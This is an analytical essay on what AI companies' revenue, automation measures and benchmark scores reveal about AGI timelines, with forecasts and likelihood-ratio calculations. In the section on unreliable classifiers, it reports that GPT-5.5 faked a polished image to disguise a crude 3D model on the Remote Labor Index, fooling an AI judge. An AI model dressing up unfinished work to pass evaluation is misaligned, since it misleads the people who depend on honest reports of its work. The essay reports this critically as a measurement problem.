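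Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in one quarter. A commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's argument had seemed to make this unlikely. Kokotajlo agreed that he had been surprised but stood by what he had written.

He could reasonably do both. His argument is about what has to change for revenue to keep growing once a company can no longer move more compute to customers, and it doesn't set a maximum for revenue. A company is very unlikely to have tripled its compute in three months. His mistake was to assume that revenue per unit of compute, or the share of compute used for customers, would rise slowly. After one such surprise, his argument is a weaker reason to expect growth to slow, but it is still a good reason to treat revenue growth well beyond compute growth as more informative than revenue growth that only keeps up with it.

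### From capability scores to a date

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published in August, links revenue to capability directly. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The best models scored 161 at the time, and the score was rising by 15 points a year. The method has four steps:

1. Fit revenue at the leading AI company as an exponential function of ECI. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.
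2. Adjust the relationship for the future. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses its median estimate of five- to sevenfold annual growth instead of Anthropic's tenfold trend. At 15 ECI points a year, sixfold growth means that revenue grows tenfold for every 19 points.
3. Guess how much the leading company will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives, and convert that revenue into an ECI score.
4. Use a model of AI progress to predict when the best AI will reach that score.

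If *R* is current revenue, *A* is revenue when the Automated Coder arrives, and *s* is the number of points that go with a tenfold rise in revenue, the score in the third step is

required ECI = 161 + *s* × log₁₀(*A* / *R*)

Suppose *R* is Anthropic's $65 billion, *s* is 19.3 and *A* is an illustrative $500 billion. Then *A*/*R* is 7.7, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.89. Multiplying that by *s* gives 17, so the Automated Coder needs 17 more points, or an ECI of 178. At 15 points a year, AI reaches that score in the autumn of 2027. If *A* is $2 trillion, the date is the summer of 2028.

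If ECI rises at a steady pace, this method gives the same date as extrapolating sixfold growth over time. It is useful when the pace changes. If companies built data centres more slowly and ECI rose by only 8 points a year, the same 17 points would take until autumn 2028. If AI sped up AI research, the date would be earlier.

The project combines this method with two others, one based on the length of the tasks in METR's tests and one based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. All three forecasters give uplift the most weight because they find it easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder implies than how much revenue. Kokotajlo gives uplift about half the weight and the other two methods the rest, according to figures from the project's website that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's post. His median using uplift alone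 is October 2027.

The forecasters then adjust the combined result for whatever they think the model leaves out. In August their final dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
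| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The paper acknowledges that its revenue method ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers. Even if those stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI. The paper tries to allow for this through its choice of parameters, so much of the result rests on judgment.

### Do three methods count as three pieces of evidence?

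All three methods gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, and it made him somewhat more confident.

The agreement between the three dates is some evidence for them, but much weaker evidence than if the methods were unrelated. Each method mainly determines how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The same model then predicts when AI will become that capable, so an error in the model would shift all three dates. The inputs also have a common cause, since a better coding agent completes longer tasks, saves engineers more time and sells better.

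The same person also picks the parameters for each method, with a lot of room for choice. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when an Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. But estimates of current uplift vary widely. METR's range is 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, while the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

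The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

Revenue and uplift can also diverge. At one point the project estimated that leading AI companies' revenue had reached about 80% of what *AI 2027* predicted, while uplift had reached only 17%. Part of the shortfall came from the forecasters lowering their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Still, someone who followed only revenue would have thought the scenario was nearly on schedule.

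### A test of the link between ECI and revenue

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and ECI rose by a fairly steady amount each year. Any two quantities that grow steadily over time will appear closely related, whether or not one causes the other. To test the link, we need a period in which one of them changes pace.

Such a period may have begun in October 2025. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since then as before. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese-language account from 凤凰网, reports that the index went from rising roughly 15 points a year to 29. If revenue still grew tenfold for every 15 points, it would grow about 86-fold a year at 29 points, or about 32-fold at the more cautious figure of 19.3 points.

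Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion at the end of October 2026, a pace of 14-fold a year. That is faster than before, but much slower than the link predicts. On these figures, a tenfold rise in revenue went with a gain of about 25 points instead of 15.

The test isn't decisive. METR's estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one judges the difficulty of the test questions. At 1.1, the original link predicts nearly 13-fold growth, which is close to what happened. METR also measured models inside Anthropic, and customers can't pay for a model before its release.

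If capability did speed up that much, the three factors probably explain why revenue didn't keep up. Revenue understates technical progress when compute limits sales. Anthropic would have needed vastly more compute to serve 86 times as many requests, or customers willing to pay vastly more for each one. It was already renting expensive compute at short notice to support 14-fold growth.

The AI Futures Project responded to METR's study much more strongly than it had to any revenue figure. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of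 arriving before 2029. The forecasters name METR's report as the main reason for the change, and none of the five simple models they list uses revenue. They had much less need to infer how fast capability was improving from revenue once they had a direct estimate.

### Progress and diffusion

Most outsiders can't see inside AI companies, so they still have to infer AI progress from sales. To separate the causes of revenue growth, You and Bye distinguish progress, meaning that models get better, from diffusion, meaning that more people use existing models. Growth from diffusion usually slows a lot within a few years as new users run out, while growth from progress can continue as long as models keep improving.

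Growth from better models is hard to separate from growth from diffusion because each improvement may start a new round of diffusion. A firm that adopts a coding agent in June 2026 may be responding to a model that became good enough in November 2025. Its first payment is diffusion in the sense that the model was already on sale, but the firm would not have paid for the previous model. You and Bye therefore think it matters whether each new level of capability creates its own adoption curve or whether the AI market as a whole fills up.

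Their main example of a new curve is the coding agents of late 2025, which they suggest had crossed a critical threshold of usefulness, as ChatGPT did in 2022.

A simple calculation shows why usefulness can have a threshold even if capability improves smoothly. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to do a task by hand. Giving it to an agent takes 20 minutes of explaining and checking, and if the agent fails, the programmer has to do the task anyway. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is

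20 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time wastes two minutes per task on average, so nobody should buy it. One that succeeds 40% of the time saves four minutes. Improving from 30% to 40% therefore creates a market, though the same gain from 20% to 30% would not have led to any sales.

A modest technical improvement can therefore lead to a jump in revenue, while a large one can barely raise sales if it doesn't carry the model past a threshold. Product design also affects revenue. ChatGPT's chat window, which anyone could use, helped it reach customers that GPT-3 had not.

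This makes the surge of early 2026 real evidence of progress, but weak evidence of how fast that progress is. It also doesn't show how many more thresholds models will cross before they run out of work to do. The next threshold could be large projects or white-collar work outside coding, the two candidates that You and Bye mention. If models cross both soon, revenue could keep multiplying. If they stay just below them, the surge in coding could fade as OpenAI's growth did after ChatGPT.

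Revenue growth already shows some sign of slowing. The two companies' combined run rate was about $55 billion at the end of March, according to You and Bye, nearly double what it was three months earlier. The next doubling took around four months. They warn that the dates are too uncertain to support a strong conclusion, and a four-month doubling is still faster than any in 2025.

At the end of September 2026, customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then (a net revenue retention of about 900%). If that figure covers all customers and compares the same two quarters, these customers accounted for about $12.4 billion of the third quarter's $17.0 billion in revenue, or nearly three-quarters.

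Most of the growth thus seems to have come from firms that were already paying Anthropic rather than from new customers. But AI use can also spread within a firm. A bank that tried Claude with 50 programmers in 2025 and gave it to 450 in 2026 would spend nine times as much even if the model had stayed the same. If the original 50 instead began giving it whole projects, the bank's spending might rise just as much, and that would be a much better sign of progress.

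### When prices hide progress

Revenue can also understate progress, because it depends on price as well as use. If an AI company cuts its prices by 80% and customers buy four times as much, revenue falls by a fifth. A forecaster who looked only at revenue would miss the growth in use.

When rivals are close, what a company can charge depends more on its lead over them than on how good its model is. According to Semafor, OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war with Chinese developers by August 2026, and some of those developers offered only slightly less advanced models at a large discount. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

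Suppose a customer gets $100 of value from using the leading company's model for a task, and $90 from using a rival's model, which costs $5. The rival's model leaves the customer $85 better off, so the leader can charge at most $15. A year later, the task is worth $200 with the leader's model and $195 with the rival's. If the rival still charges $5, the leader can charge at most $10 per task, a third less than before, even though its model is worth twice as much to the customer.

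Price cuts and discounts have had a small effect on Anthropic's revenue growth so far. Without them, its third-quarter revenue would have been roughly $600 million higher and would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had bought just as much.

The main concern in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) is that Anthropic has committed to years of compute purchases while its customers can leave whenever they like. If demand weakened, a company in this position would have good reason to sell computer time cheaply, because it must pay for the computers anyway. Revenue per unit of compute would then fall, but the fall would be weak evidence that the models had stopped improving.

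Revenue can also keep rising while capability stands still. One reader of the August update trusted the revenue method least of the three for this reason, arguing that much of the year's income came from corporate trials and suppliers' financing. Trials are unlikely to explain most of Anthropic's growth, because spending by existing customers rose nine-fold, though some of those customers may be AI start-ups spending investors' money.

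### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful figure would be how much long-standing customers spend on the same model at the same price. If their spending keeps rising between releases, the growth comes from diffusion, because customers are finding more uses for the same capability. A jump in their spending when a better model arrives would mostly reflect progress in the models.

Suppose such customers spend 5% more each month between releases, and an extra 40% after each of three releases in a year. Diffusion multiplies their spending by 1.05¹², or about 1.8, and new models multiply it by 1.4³, or about 2.7, so total spending grows 4.9-fold. Since the factors multiply, we can split the growth in proportion to their logarithms, with 37% coming from diffusion and 63% from new models.

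OpenAI's summer is the closest thing to a public example of better models raising revenue. Its sales grew by 18% in the second quarter, or a little under 6% a month. In July, when it released new models, its revenue from business customers rose by 32%. The two figures cover different groups of customers, and some of the July revenue may have come from Anthropic's customers or a marketing push. But diffusion rarely speeds up fivefold from one month to the next, so it can't easily explain a jump that large. The run rate then levelled off between September and November, so the new models don't seem to have started a long period of growth.

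Even with good data, outsiders could misjudge how much a new model adds to revenue. Customers may delay a project because they expect a better model next month, which would make the release look more important than it was. They also tend to switch to the new model as soon as it comes out, so falling sales of the old one wouldn't mean its users had lost interest. Customers who stay on one version for regulatory or technical reasons would be a better comparison group, if there are enough of them.

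Companies could clear up much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing how much compute they use to serve customers, how much text their models process for those customers, and the average price they charge. Text processed per customer would show whether people were using AI more, and the price would show how much competition was holding revenue down. Neither figure would show whether people still check every line of the output.

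## Would revenue from fully automated work be stronger evidence?

Automation revenue comes from AI that completes work without a person working alongside it. For example, a company might buy finished software that none of its programmers worked on, rather than AI that makes its programmers faster. Whether people still check the output matters because it distinguishes AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. A forecaster with short timelines should expect a lot of automation revenue soon, whereas revenue from tools that help people is compatible with almost any date for AGI.

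The kind of revenue may matter more than the amount. If AI companies earned $50 billion a year by replacing accountants, translators and paralegals, that would be better evidence that AGI is near than $500 billion from coding assistants. But AI companies don't report how much of their revenue comes from replacing workers, and AI that could do only routine work would also earn some revenue that way.

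### Assistance, delegated tasks and whole jobs

An insurance company could use AI in its claims department in three ways. It pays for assistance if a claims handler asks AI to summarise a medical report and then decides the claim. It pays for a delegated task if AI processes a batch of simple claims and the handler looks over the results. It pays for a whole job if there is no handler, and AI also chases missing documents, spots new kinds of fraud and deals with angry customers.

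The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow and a fast path to AGI. On the slow path, people keep finding self-contained pieces of their work to hand to AI, and some companies make fortunes, but in 2035 the economy still works much as it did before. On the fast path, AI fits into a workplace as a new employee would, so its use spreads well beyond enthusiasts. Even on this path, the essay's author doubts that AI could replace people in over 95% of economic activity before the end of 2028.

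Under both views, people delegate tasks to AI. The views differ mainly over how soon AI takes over whole jobs. The dates below are rough estimates of what each view implies, since hardly anyone has published forecasts in these terms.

| What customers pay for | If AGI arrives by about 2030 | If AGI arrives after about 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistance | Already common | Already common |
| Delegated tasks | Common in most office work by 2028 | Common in software now, and in most office work during the 2030s |
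| Whole jobs in many occupations | From about 2028 to the early 2030s | Not before the 2040s, apart from some routine jobs |

Someone who expects AGI by 2030 but slow diffusion would give a later whole-job date, so these payments distinguish the views less clearly than the table suggests.

### Why assistance can earn so much

Suppose a programmer costs an employer $150,000 a year, and a coding tool saves one hour of each eight-hour day. The saved time is worth about $19,000 a year. The employer can pay $18,000 a year for the tool and come out slightly ahead without cutting any jobs.

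Some customers already spend about that much. A Chinese analysis of Anthropic's share-listing documents, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, gives figures for the third quarter of 2026. Users of the company's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users, who did use Claude Code, spent about 20 times as much, or up to $18,000 a year.

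Replacing the programmer is much harder, because AI has to do everything in the job. If AI instantly does a share *a* of someone's work and the person does the rest at the usual speed, their output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

This is a simple case of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much speeding up one part of a computer speeds up the whole. Output doubles if AI does half of the work and rises tenfold if it does 90%, but the employer still needs a person for the rest. The rest might include judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations, which Claude users mentioned most often when Anthropic asked them in a survey what AI would never be able to do.

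AI also has to be far more reliable if nobody checks its work. Suppose a job involves 50 steps a week that must all go right. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time makes at least one mistake in 39% of weeks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9%, that falls to 5% of weeks. Someone who checks every step would hardly notice the improvement, but it could determine whether the employer needs a checker.

Staff cuts don't prove that AI can do whole jobs, though. If AI does half of each person's work in a team of ten claims handlers, five people can do the rest.

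### How Anthropic measures automation

Anthropic's Economic Index is a regular series of data on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how much autonomy the user gave Claude in each conversation and whether Claude succeeded.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. That covers directive use, such as asking for a translation, and feedback loops, such as asking for an email and then for a more casual version. Conversations in which the user stays more involved count as augmentation.

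Many businesses use Claude through its API, which lets their own software send it requests. API use looks more automated than chat, in part because of how it works. A program might send 10,000 invoices to be sorted without any back-and-forth about the answers, so its requests are directive by design. API customers also make fewer personal requests, which account for about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and almost half at weekends.

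But an automated request can be part of work that a person is still doing. If a law firm's research tool calls Claude whenever a lawyer types a search, no person appears in the API traffic, yet the lawyer is still doing the research.

The June edition also compares chat with Claude Code. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of AI autonomy, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from people asking for different things.

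Better models don't explain all of this. Among conversations that used Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Measured autonomy can therefore rise because customers switch from a chat window to an agent, even if the models don't improve.

### Tokens and finished work

Anthropic's accounts divide its revenue by how customers pay. Usage-based customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and subscribers pay a fixed price. 华尔街见闻 gives the split:

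| Period | Usage-based revenue | Subscription revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $3.80 billion (83%) | $0.79 billion (17%) |
| First half of 2026 | $13.06 billion (80%) | $3.22 billion (20%) |

Usage-based revenue seems to be a poor measure of revenue from automated work, even though agents use far more tokens than chats do. Anthropic's subscription revenue grew faster, reaching 4.1 times as much in half of 2026 as in all of 2025, compared with 3.4 times for usage-based revenue. If the billing method tracked automation, automated work would have become a smaller part of the business just as the use of coding agents was growing rapidly.

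A customer who uses more tokens does not necessarily get more finished work. An agent that succeeds on its fifth attempt may use five times as many tokens as one that succeeds on its first. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar says customers are deploying more agents and using more tokens per task, both of which raise Anthropic's revenue.

Efficiency gains, by contrast, can reduce revenue from the same amount of work. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). If customers gave the new model the same tasks, Anthropic would earn 40% less from them. Customers would have to delegate two-thirds more work to keep its revenue level.

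The June Economic Index contains some evidence that tokens and human effort rise together. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and people took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic concludes that this looks more like AI adding to people's work than displacing them. But Claude also tended to have more autonomy on the types of output that used more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68 in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. So token use is related to delegation, but too loosely to calculate one from the other.

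Delegated work also creates work for people. By August 2026, Anthropic's staff were running six hours of interactive agent work for each hour they worked themselves. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### Can AI complete paid projects?

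The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether AI can replace a person on a paid project. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance assignments. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, Scale AI reports.

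An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and tries to complete the project alone. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as much as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic results quoted in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

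These scores show that little of the early revenue needed AI that could replace freelancers. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined run rate of $30 billion less than three months after the best agent could complete only one freelance project in forty. Since then, the automation rate has risen about sixteenfold, while revenue has risen a little over fourfold from $30 billion. The test has therefore been much better evidence than sales of whether AI is becoming able to work alone.

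A customer's AI bill can also be misleading because it includes failed attempts. In this test, the evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with $200 for the median freelance project. At a 41.3% success rate and the same spending, the cost would fall to about $360. Actual spending may be well below the limit, and some projects are worth far more than the median. Still, less reliable AI can bring in more revenue per acceptable result than more reliable AI, at least until customers give up.

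Completing projects is also easier than doing a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the test's projects are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can automate whole digital professions. Their employer, Epoch AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

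OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Some clients may be using AI instead of hiring anyone, but others are paying people more to work with it.

### Breadth beyond software

A general substitute for human experts would be useful in many professions. Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude use but only 4% of US employment, according to the June Economic Index. If other countries have a similar mix of jobs, use of Claude per worker is roughly ten times as high in those occupations as elsewhere.

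Spending relative to wages would be a useful measure of breadth. An employer who spends under $75 a month on AI for an office worker spends less than $900 a year, or about 1% of a $75,000 salary. The $18,000 that an employer might spend on a heavy Claude Code user is 12% of a programmer's $150,000 salary. A forecaster could count the occupations in which employers' AI spending exceeds 10% of wages. At present, software may be the only large occupation that comes close, and only for the heaviest users.

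The evidence that use is broadening is mixed. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of chat use in November 2025, up slightly from three months earlier, and that business API use was also becoming more concentrated. By June 2026, though, Claude's newest users were bringing it tasks from lower-paid occupations. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 called concentration in a few tasks and places a hallmark of early adoption, so we would expect to see it under both views.

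Revenue from automated work in many professions would be more informative if it came quickly. If AI is close to general human ability, a new model should become useful to accountants, architects and paralegals at about the same time, whereas if developers have to solve each profession separately, revenue should spread from one to the next. Slow spread would be weaker evidence against short timelines than fast spread would be for them, because some forecasters expect AI to master AI research long before it does everyone else's job.

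### The missing financial payoff

Automation should eventually show up in the financial results of AI companies' customers. An employer that replaces staff with cheaper AI cuts its costs, so its profits should rise, at least until competitors do the same.

In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that this had not happened outside the technology sector. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* puts the financial payoff for the rest of corporate America at zero. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the claim rocked Wall Street, and also covers the Goldman Sachs view given in its title.

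Other evidence suggests that customers are profiting from Claude. The number of organisations that had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. In the June survey, 86% of respondents said that Claude made them faster. But willingness to pay doesn't prove that customers are profiting, and people who answer a survey of regular Claude users are likely to think well of it.

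For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 firms that use Claude. They heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. The firms are Anthropic's own customers, so they may be unusually satisfied. Still, reduced hiring would help explain why savings are slow to appear. If 10% of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces half of them, its workforce is only 5% smaller after a year.

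The savings may also be too small to see in company profits. Suppose American companies outside technology earn $3 trillion a year in profit, spend $40 billion on AI and get back twice what they spend. Their profits would rise by $40 billion, or 1.3%. Interest rates, tariffs and normal year-to-year variation can easily change profits by more than that.

Each view can explain why firms spend on AI without measured gains. On the normal-technology view, firms are paying for AI before they have reorganised around it. People with short timelines can say that models only recently became good enough to work alone, and that the savings will follow. People who think the models lack something important expect AI to speed up parts of many jobs without removing the need for workers. On the bubble view, customers are wasting their money and will stop paying.

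Apollo's finding therefore supports the bubble view more than it helps distinguish short timelines from long ones. If the chance of finding no payoff by autumn 2026 was 70% on short timelines and 85% on long ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.82. A forecaster who gave short timelines a 30% probability would lower it to 26%.

### Routine work and unreliable classifiers

Machines would also be likely to take over routine work under the normal-technology view. Automatic exchanges replaced most telephone operators without anything like general intelligence. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of doing nearly all commercial translation by 2028 if AGI is near and a 70% chance if it isn't. Seeing that happen would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favor of near AGI, even though all the revenue came from fully automated work.

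Employment statistics might not settle the matter either. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models jobs as bundles of tasks. AI automates some tasks, makes workers more productive at others, and leaves the rest unchanged. Unemployment in 2030 stays within its historical range even in a scenario where AI roughly doubles economic growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only if growth is faster than any in history. In this model, AI could automate many tasks before unemployment became unusually high.

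Measures of automation also depend on who or what classifies the conversations. Suppose 35 of 100 conversations are directive, 15 are feedback loops and 50 are neither. Anthropic's definition counts the first two groups as automation, which gives a share of 50%. A researcher who counts feedback loops as collaboration would put it at 35%. Under either definition, the transcript doesn't show whether the user later discarded the result.

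The Remote Labor Index gives a clear example of a classifier going wrong. Its developers built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and calibrated it on earlier models, for which it closely matched the human automation rate of 3.3%. Then they tried it on newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it greatly exaggerated how much they had improved. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom whose 3D model was crude. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are bad at. Anthropic's classifier does a different and probably easier job, so its errors may not be as large. But if AI does the classifying, a rising automation share could partly reflect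 AI getting better at making work look finished.

### Which features would be the strongest evidence?

The estimates below are judgments. They give the chance of seeing each feature by the end of 2028 if AGI arrives by about 2030, and the chance if it arrives after about 2040. The last two columns give the likelihood ratios in favour of short timelines if the feature appears and if it doesn't.

| Feature by the end of 2028 | Short timelines | Long timelines | Ratio if it appears | Ratio if it doesn't |
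| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does most of the work alone in ten unrelated occupations | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 |
| Sellers in several professions guarantee finished work that no person has reviewed | 40% | 8% | 5 | 0.65 |
| Customers in many sectors cut staff budgets as they spend more on AI | 45% | 15% | 3 | 0.65 |
| Customers pay at least half of the human wage for each acceptable result | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.94 |

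Breadth across occupations comes first because it is hardest to explain with a narrow tool. A developer can build a very good translation system without getting much closer to AGI, but ten such successes in unrelated fields within two years would suggest that AI had acquired some general ability. The occupations have to be different enough that automating ten kinds of data entry wouldn't count.

Contracts without human review are good evidence of reliability, since a seller that guarantees the work loses money on every mistake. They are weaker evidence than breadth because a seller can choose easy cases, exclude unusual ones or insure against errors. The absence of such contracts would be fairly weak evidence that AI can't do the work, because laws and professional rules may require a human signature long after it can.

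Staff budgets are closer to what people care about, but they change for too many reasons besides AI. Employers cut jobs in recessions, move work abroad and sometimes credit AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Even cuts that AI caused might come from AI doing half of everyone's work rather than fully automating any job. The evidence would be better if employers in many sectors cut staff while producing more, and never rehired.

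Competition would probably keep AI prices well below wages even if AI had become a substitute for workers. The newsletter Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour, which is less than 8% of the wage of a human engineer who earns $75 an hour. The low price could mean that the model does only a small part of the job, or that it does the whole job and rivals would undercut a higher price. A price close to human wages would also be ambiguous, because the customer may have no cheaper supplier.

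Multiplying the four ratios would give 225, which is far too high because the features tend to occur together. AI that worked alone in ten occupations would make guarantees and staff cuts much more likely, regardless of when AGI arrives.

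## Would continued rapid growth at a much larger scale tell the views apart?

AI companies don't report how much they earn from work that nobody checks, so forecasters will probably have to rely on total revenue for some time. Total revenue has been weak evidence about timelines so far, partly because an industry heading for AGI and one that will become large but stay ordinary can grow equally fast while both are small. But if revenue keeps multiplying, it will eventually exceed anything an ordinary industry could earn.

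### When the forecasts separate

Suppose the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is $100 billion a year, roughly the figure for August 2026, and is quadrupling every year. An optimist expects that pace to continue. A cautious forecaster expects the percentage growth rate to fall by 40% each time revenue doubles, within the range of a third to a half in ICONIQ's data on fast-growing software companies.

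Fourfold growth is a growth rate of 300% a year, so revenue first doubles in six months under either forecast. The cautious forecaster then lowers the rate to 180%, and the second doubling takes eight months. The third takes eleven months at 108%, and the fourth takes almost seventeen at 65%.

| Years from August 2026 | Slowing growth | Constant growth | Likelihood ratio if revenue follows constant growth |
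| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $335 billion | $400 billion | 1.1 |
| 2 | $733 billion | $1.6 trillion | 1.8 |
| 3 | $1.2 trillion | $6.4 trillion | 6 |
| 3.5 | $1.6 trillion | $12.8 trillion | 12 |

The last column uses the same bell curve as the earlier calculation for 2026, with a σ of 0.5 for one year. If the yearly surprises are independent, σ grows with the square root of the number of years and reaches 0.87 after three.

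One more good year would therefore be almost no evidence for either view, because the cautious forecaster also expects revenue to more than triple. Three good years would be much stronger evidence for AGI, but the ratio of 6 overstates it, because forecasters who are too low one year may well be too low the next, as many were in 2025 and 2026. If errors persist completely, the ratio after three years is only 1.8.

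Evidence for constant growth is also weaker evidence for short timelines, because one doesn't guarantee the other. Suppose people with short timelines give constant growth a 50% chance, people with long timelines give it 5%, and both give the rest to slowing growth. Evidence that favours constant growth over slowing growth by a ratio of 6 then favours short timelines by a ratio of (0.5 × 6 + 0.5) / (0.05 × 6 + 0.95), or 2.8.

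Revenue could grow quickly in 2027 for reasons that have little to do with AI capability. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, expects sales through more cloud providers to be a strong driver of growth that year, now that a contract with Microsoft no longer holds the company back, according to 杨's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Investors often assume that growth will slow much as the cautious forecaster expects, but they can be wrong about when. In the most optimistic of venture investor Tunguz's three scenarios, Anthropic's revenue grows by 150% in the first year, then by 100%, 50% and 25%. The scenarios appear to start from about $30 billion, Anthropic's approximate run rate in the spring of 2026, so the optimistic one would reach $75 billion a year later. Anthropic passed that figure in October, after about seven months.

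### What revenue would have to exceed

The next table compares both growth paths with some large quantities.

| Combined revenue | Comparable quantity | Date with constant growth | Date with slowing growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $215 billion | Nvidia's annual revenue, according to Tunguz | Early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| $1 trillion | Leading internet and smartphone companies together | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 |
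| $3 trillion | A year's growth in the world economy, at 3% | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |
| $10 trillion | Half of all wages for remote work | End of 2029 | End of 2038 |
| $20 trillion | All wages for remote work | Mid-2030 | 2046 |
| $100 trillion | The world economy today | Summer 2031 | 2080s |

You and Bye make similar comparisons. They estimate that if the recent trend continues, the leading developers will match the largest individual technology companies in one to two years and the annual growth of the world economy in less than four.

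Passing Nvidia's revenue would count only against the view that AI is a bubble. Revenue would reach that level at about the same time whether AI becomes an ordinary industry or leads to AGI, so the milestone wouldn't distinguish between them.

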